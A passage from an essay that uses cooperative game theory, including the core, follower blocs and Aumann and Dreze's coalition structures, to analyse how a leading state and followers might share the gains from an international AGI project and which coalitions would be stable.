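The money would have to come from states or companies outside the project. If later members of MacAskill's project paid more for their equity than it was worth, they would in effect be subsidising the founders. Countries that feared an AI race might be willing to do this, but each would prefer the others to pay.

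Outsiders might also find the bonus poor value. If the leader and A worked together without B, the three states would make 99 in total, so the bonus would cost outsiders 4.5 and raise the three states' output by only 1. It would be worthwhile only if outsiders themselves gained at least 4.5 from having all three states in the project, for instance because it made a catastrophe less likely.

The bonus also gives followers a reason to make their alternative look better, which could lead them to start preparing the rival project that the bonus is meant to prevent. If A and B could raise the value of their own project from 15 to 17, the necessary bonus would rise to 5.5 and each follower would get 8.5 instead of 7.5.

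### Followers that bargain as a bloc

If A and B agree to negotiate only as a bloc, the game has two players. The leader needs at least 80 and the bloc needs at least 15, which leaves 5 to bargain over. The leader can get anything from 80 to 85, and A and B share the rest.

This is close to the bloc of democracies in MacAskill's plan. He thinks forming a bloc would give them more bargaining power and make them a better check on American power. A bloc could help followers even if the core weren't empty. If A and B could make only 4 together, the core would give them at most 6 between them. As a bloc, they could get up to 20, because the leader couldn't replace one of them with the other.

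The difficulty is that the leader still has a reason to approach one of the followers separately.

| Leader's share | Each follower's share | What the leader and one follower would gain by leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 82 | 9 | 6 |
| 80 | 10 | 7 |

At (82, 9, 9), the leader and A get 91 together but could make 97 without B. The leader could offer A 12 and keep 85. Each would gain 3, while B would drop from 9 to 2. The more the bloc wins in its negotiations, the more the leader and A could gain by leaving B out.

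The bloc therefore has to bind its members. The followers could sign a treaty that bans separate AGI deals with the leader and makes any member that signs one pay the others. At (82, 9, 9), the penalty would have to be at least 6, because the leader could offer to pay it for A. A penalty of 4 would exceed A's own gain of 3 in the example, but the leader and A would still come out ahead together if the leader paid it.

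A larger bloc may also have to stop some of its members from leaving together. In the four-state game with a solo option of 85, three followers could bargain as a bloc for between 12 and 15. But they would need 18 to satisfy every pair, so two of them could always gain by dropping the third.

#### Could the democracies form such a bloc?

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and argues that the UK should help bring them together. Brookings also thinks they can preserve some independence by working together.

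But coordinating on AI policy is much less demanding than giving up the right to make a separate deal with the US. Several of the likely members depend on the US for their defence. An AI treaty's penalty for making such a deal would have to outweigh whatever the US could offer them, including in areas other than AI. This is probably the strongest objection to relying on a bloc.

The outcome also depends on when the US makes its offer. If it offered 10 to A before the bloc formed, it could keep 87, and both the US and A would do better than under (82, 9, 9). A leader that expected a bloc to form would therefore have good reason to make an offer first.

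### Choosing a smaller club

The leader could also work with A and leave B out. The club would make 97 and B would make 2, so the three states together would make only 1 less than in the full project.

*Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (Aumann and Dreze, 1974) defines a core for states that have already divided into groups. In this core, each group divides exactly what it produces among its members, and no coalition can do better by forming, even if its members come from different groups. B can therefore still make an offer to A or the leader.

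The club isn't stable by this test either, because B can outbid one of its members, as in the cycle of counter-offers. To turn down every offer from B, the leader would need 95 and A would need 13, for a total of 108, but their club makes only 97.

Aumann and Dreze prove that in any superadditive game, if the full project has no core, then no way of dividing the players into smaller groups has one. If the full project has a core, smaller groups can be stable only if they make as much in total as the full project would.

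The club needs a higher exit cost than the full project. An exit cost of 3 was enough to hold all three states together, but the club needs 5.5, with payoffs of 89.5 for the leader and 7.5 for A. This is because B gets 6 in the full project but only 2 outside the club, so it is willing to accept much less to join another state.

#### Why a club might form anyway

Aumann and Dreze include an argument by the game theorist Michael Maschler for why players may prefer a small group. Suppose any two of three players can make 8 and all three can make 9. If two of them happen to meet, they can agree on 4 each. If they invite the third, they will probably end up with 3 each, and each risks being left out.

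The leader and A are in a similar position. If they invite B and all three settle on (88, 6, 6), the two of them together get 94 instead of 97, so they would rather sign a deal before B can join the talks.

States may also form a club for reasons that are hard to put into numbers. Aumann and Dreze give the example of academics who stay in their own country although they could earn more abroad. The Five Eyes countries might prefer to work with one another because they already trust each other with secrets. But if this trust makes their project more productive, it should count towards the club's worth. Any coalition without that trust should also have a lower worth, which could make the club more stable than it looks here.

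#### Who loses?

B loses the most, getting 2 instead of the 6 it would get under (88, 6, 6), while the leader and A gain 3 between them. In the easy game, where B contributes much more, leaving it out would reduce the three states' total from 100 to 90.

These figures don't include any harm the club does to B or the rest of the world. A small club of democracies could use AGI to pressure countries outside it. Those countries might also continue their own programmes, so the club would lose some of the safety a wider agreement was supposed to provide. This is the main objection to a club whose purpose is to slow a race.

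An outside sponsor can keep the club together for less money by paying the excluded state. Paying only the leader and A would cost the sponsor 11. Paying B instead would cost 5.5, because B would then have 7.5 and would no longer accept a low offer from the leader or A. Bachrach and colleagues give a similar example, in which paying the outsider as well as the club's members halves the cost.

The equity that MacAskill's plan reserves for outsiders is less reliable because the members provide it themselves. If the leader and A paid B 5.5 out of their 97, they would have 91.5 left, so they would do better by stopping the payments.
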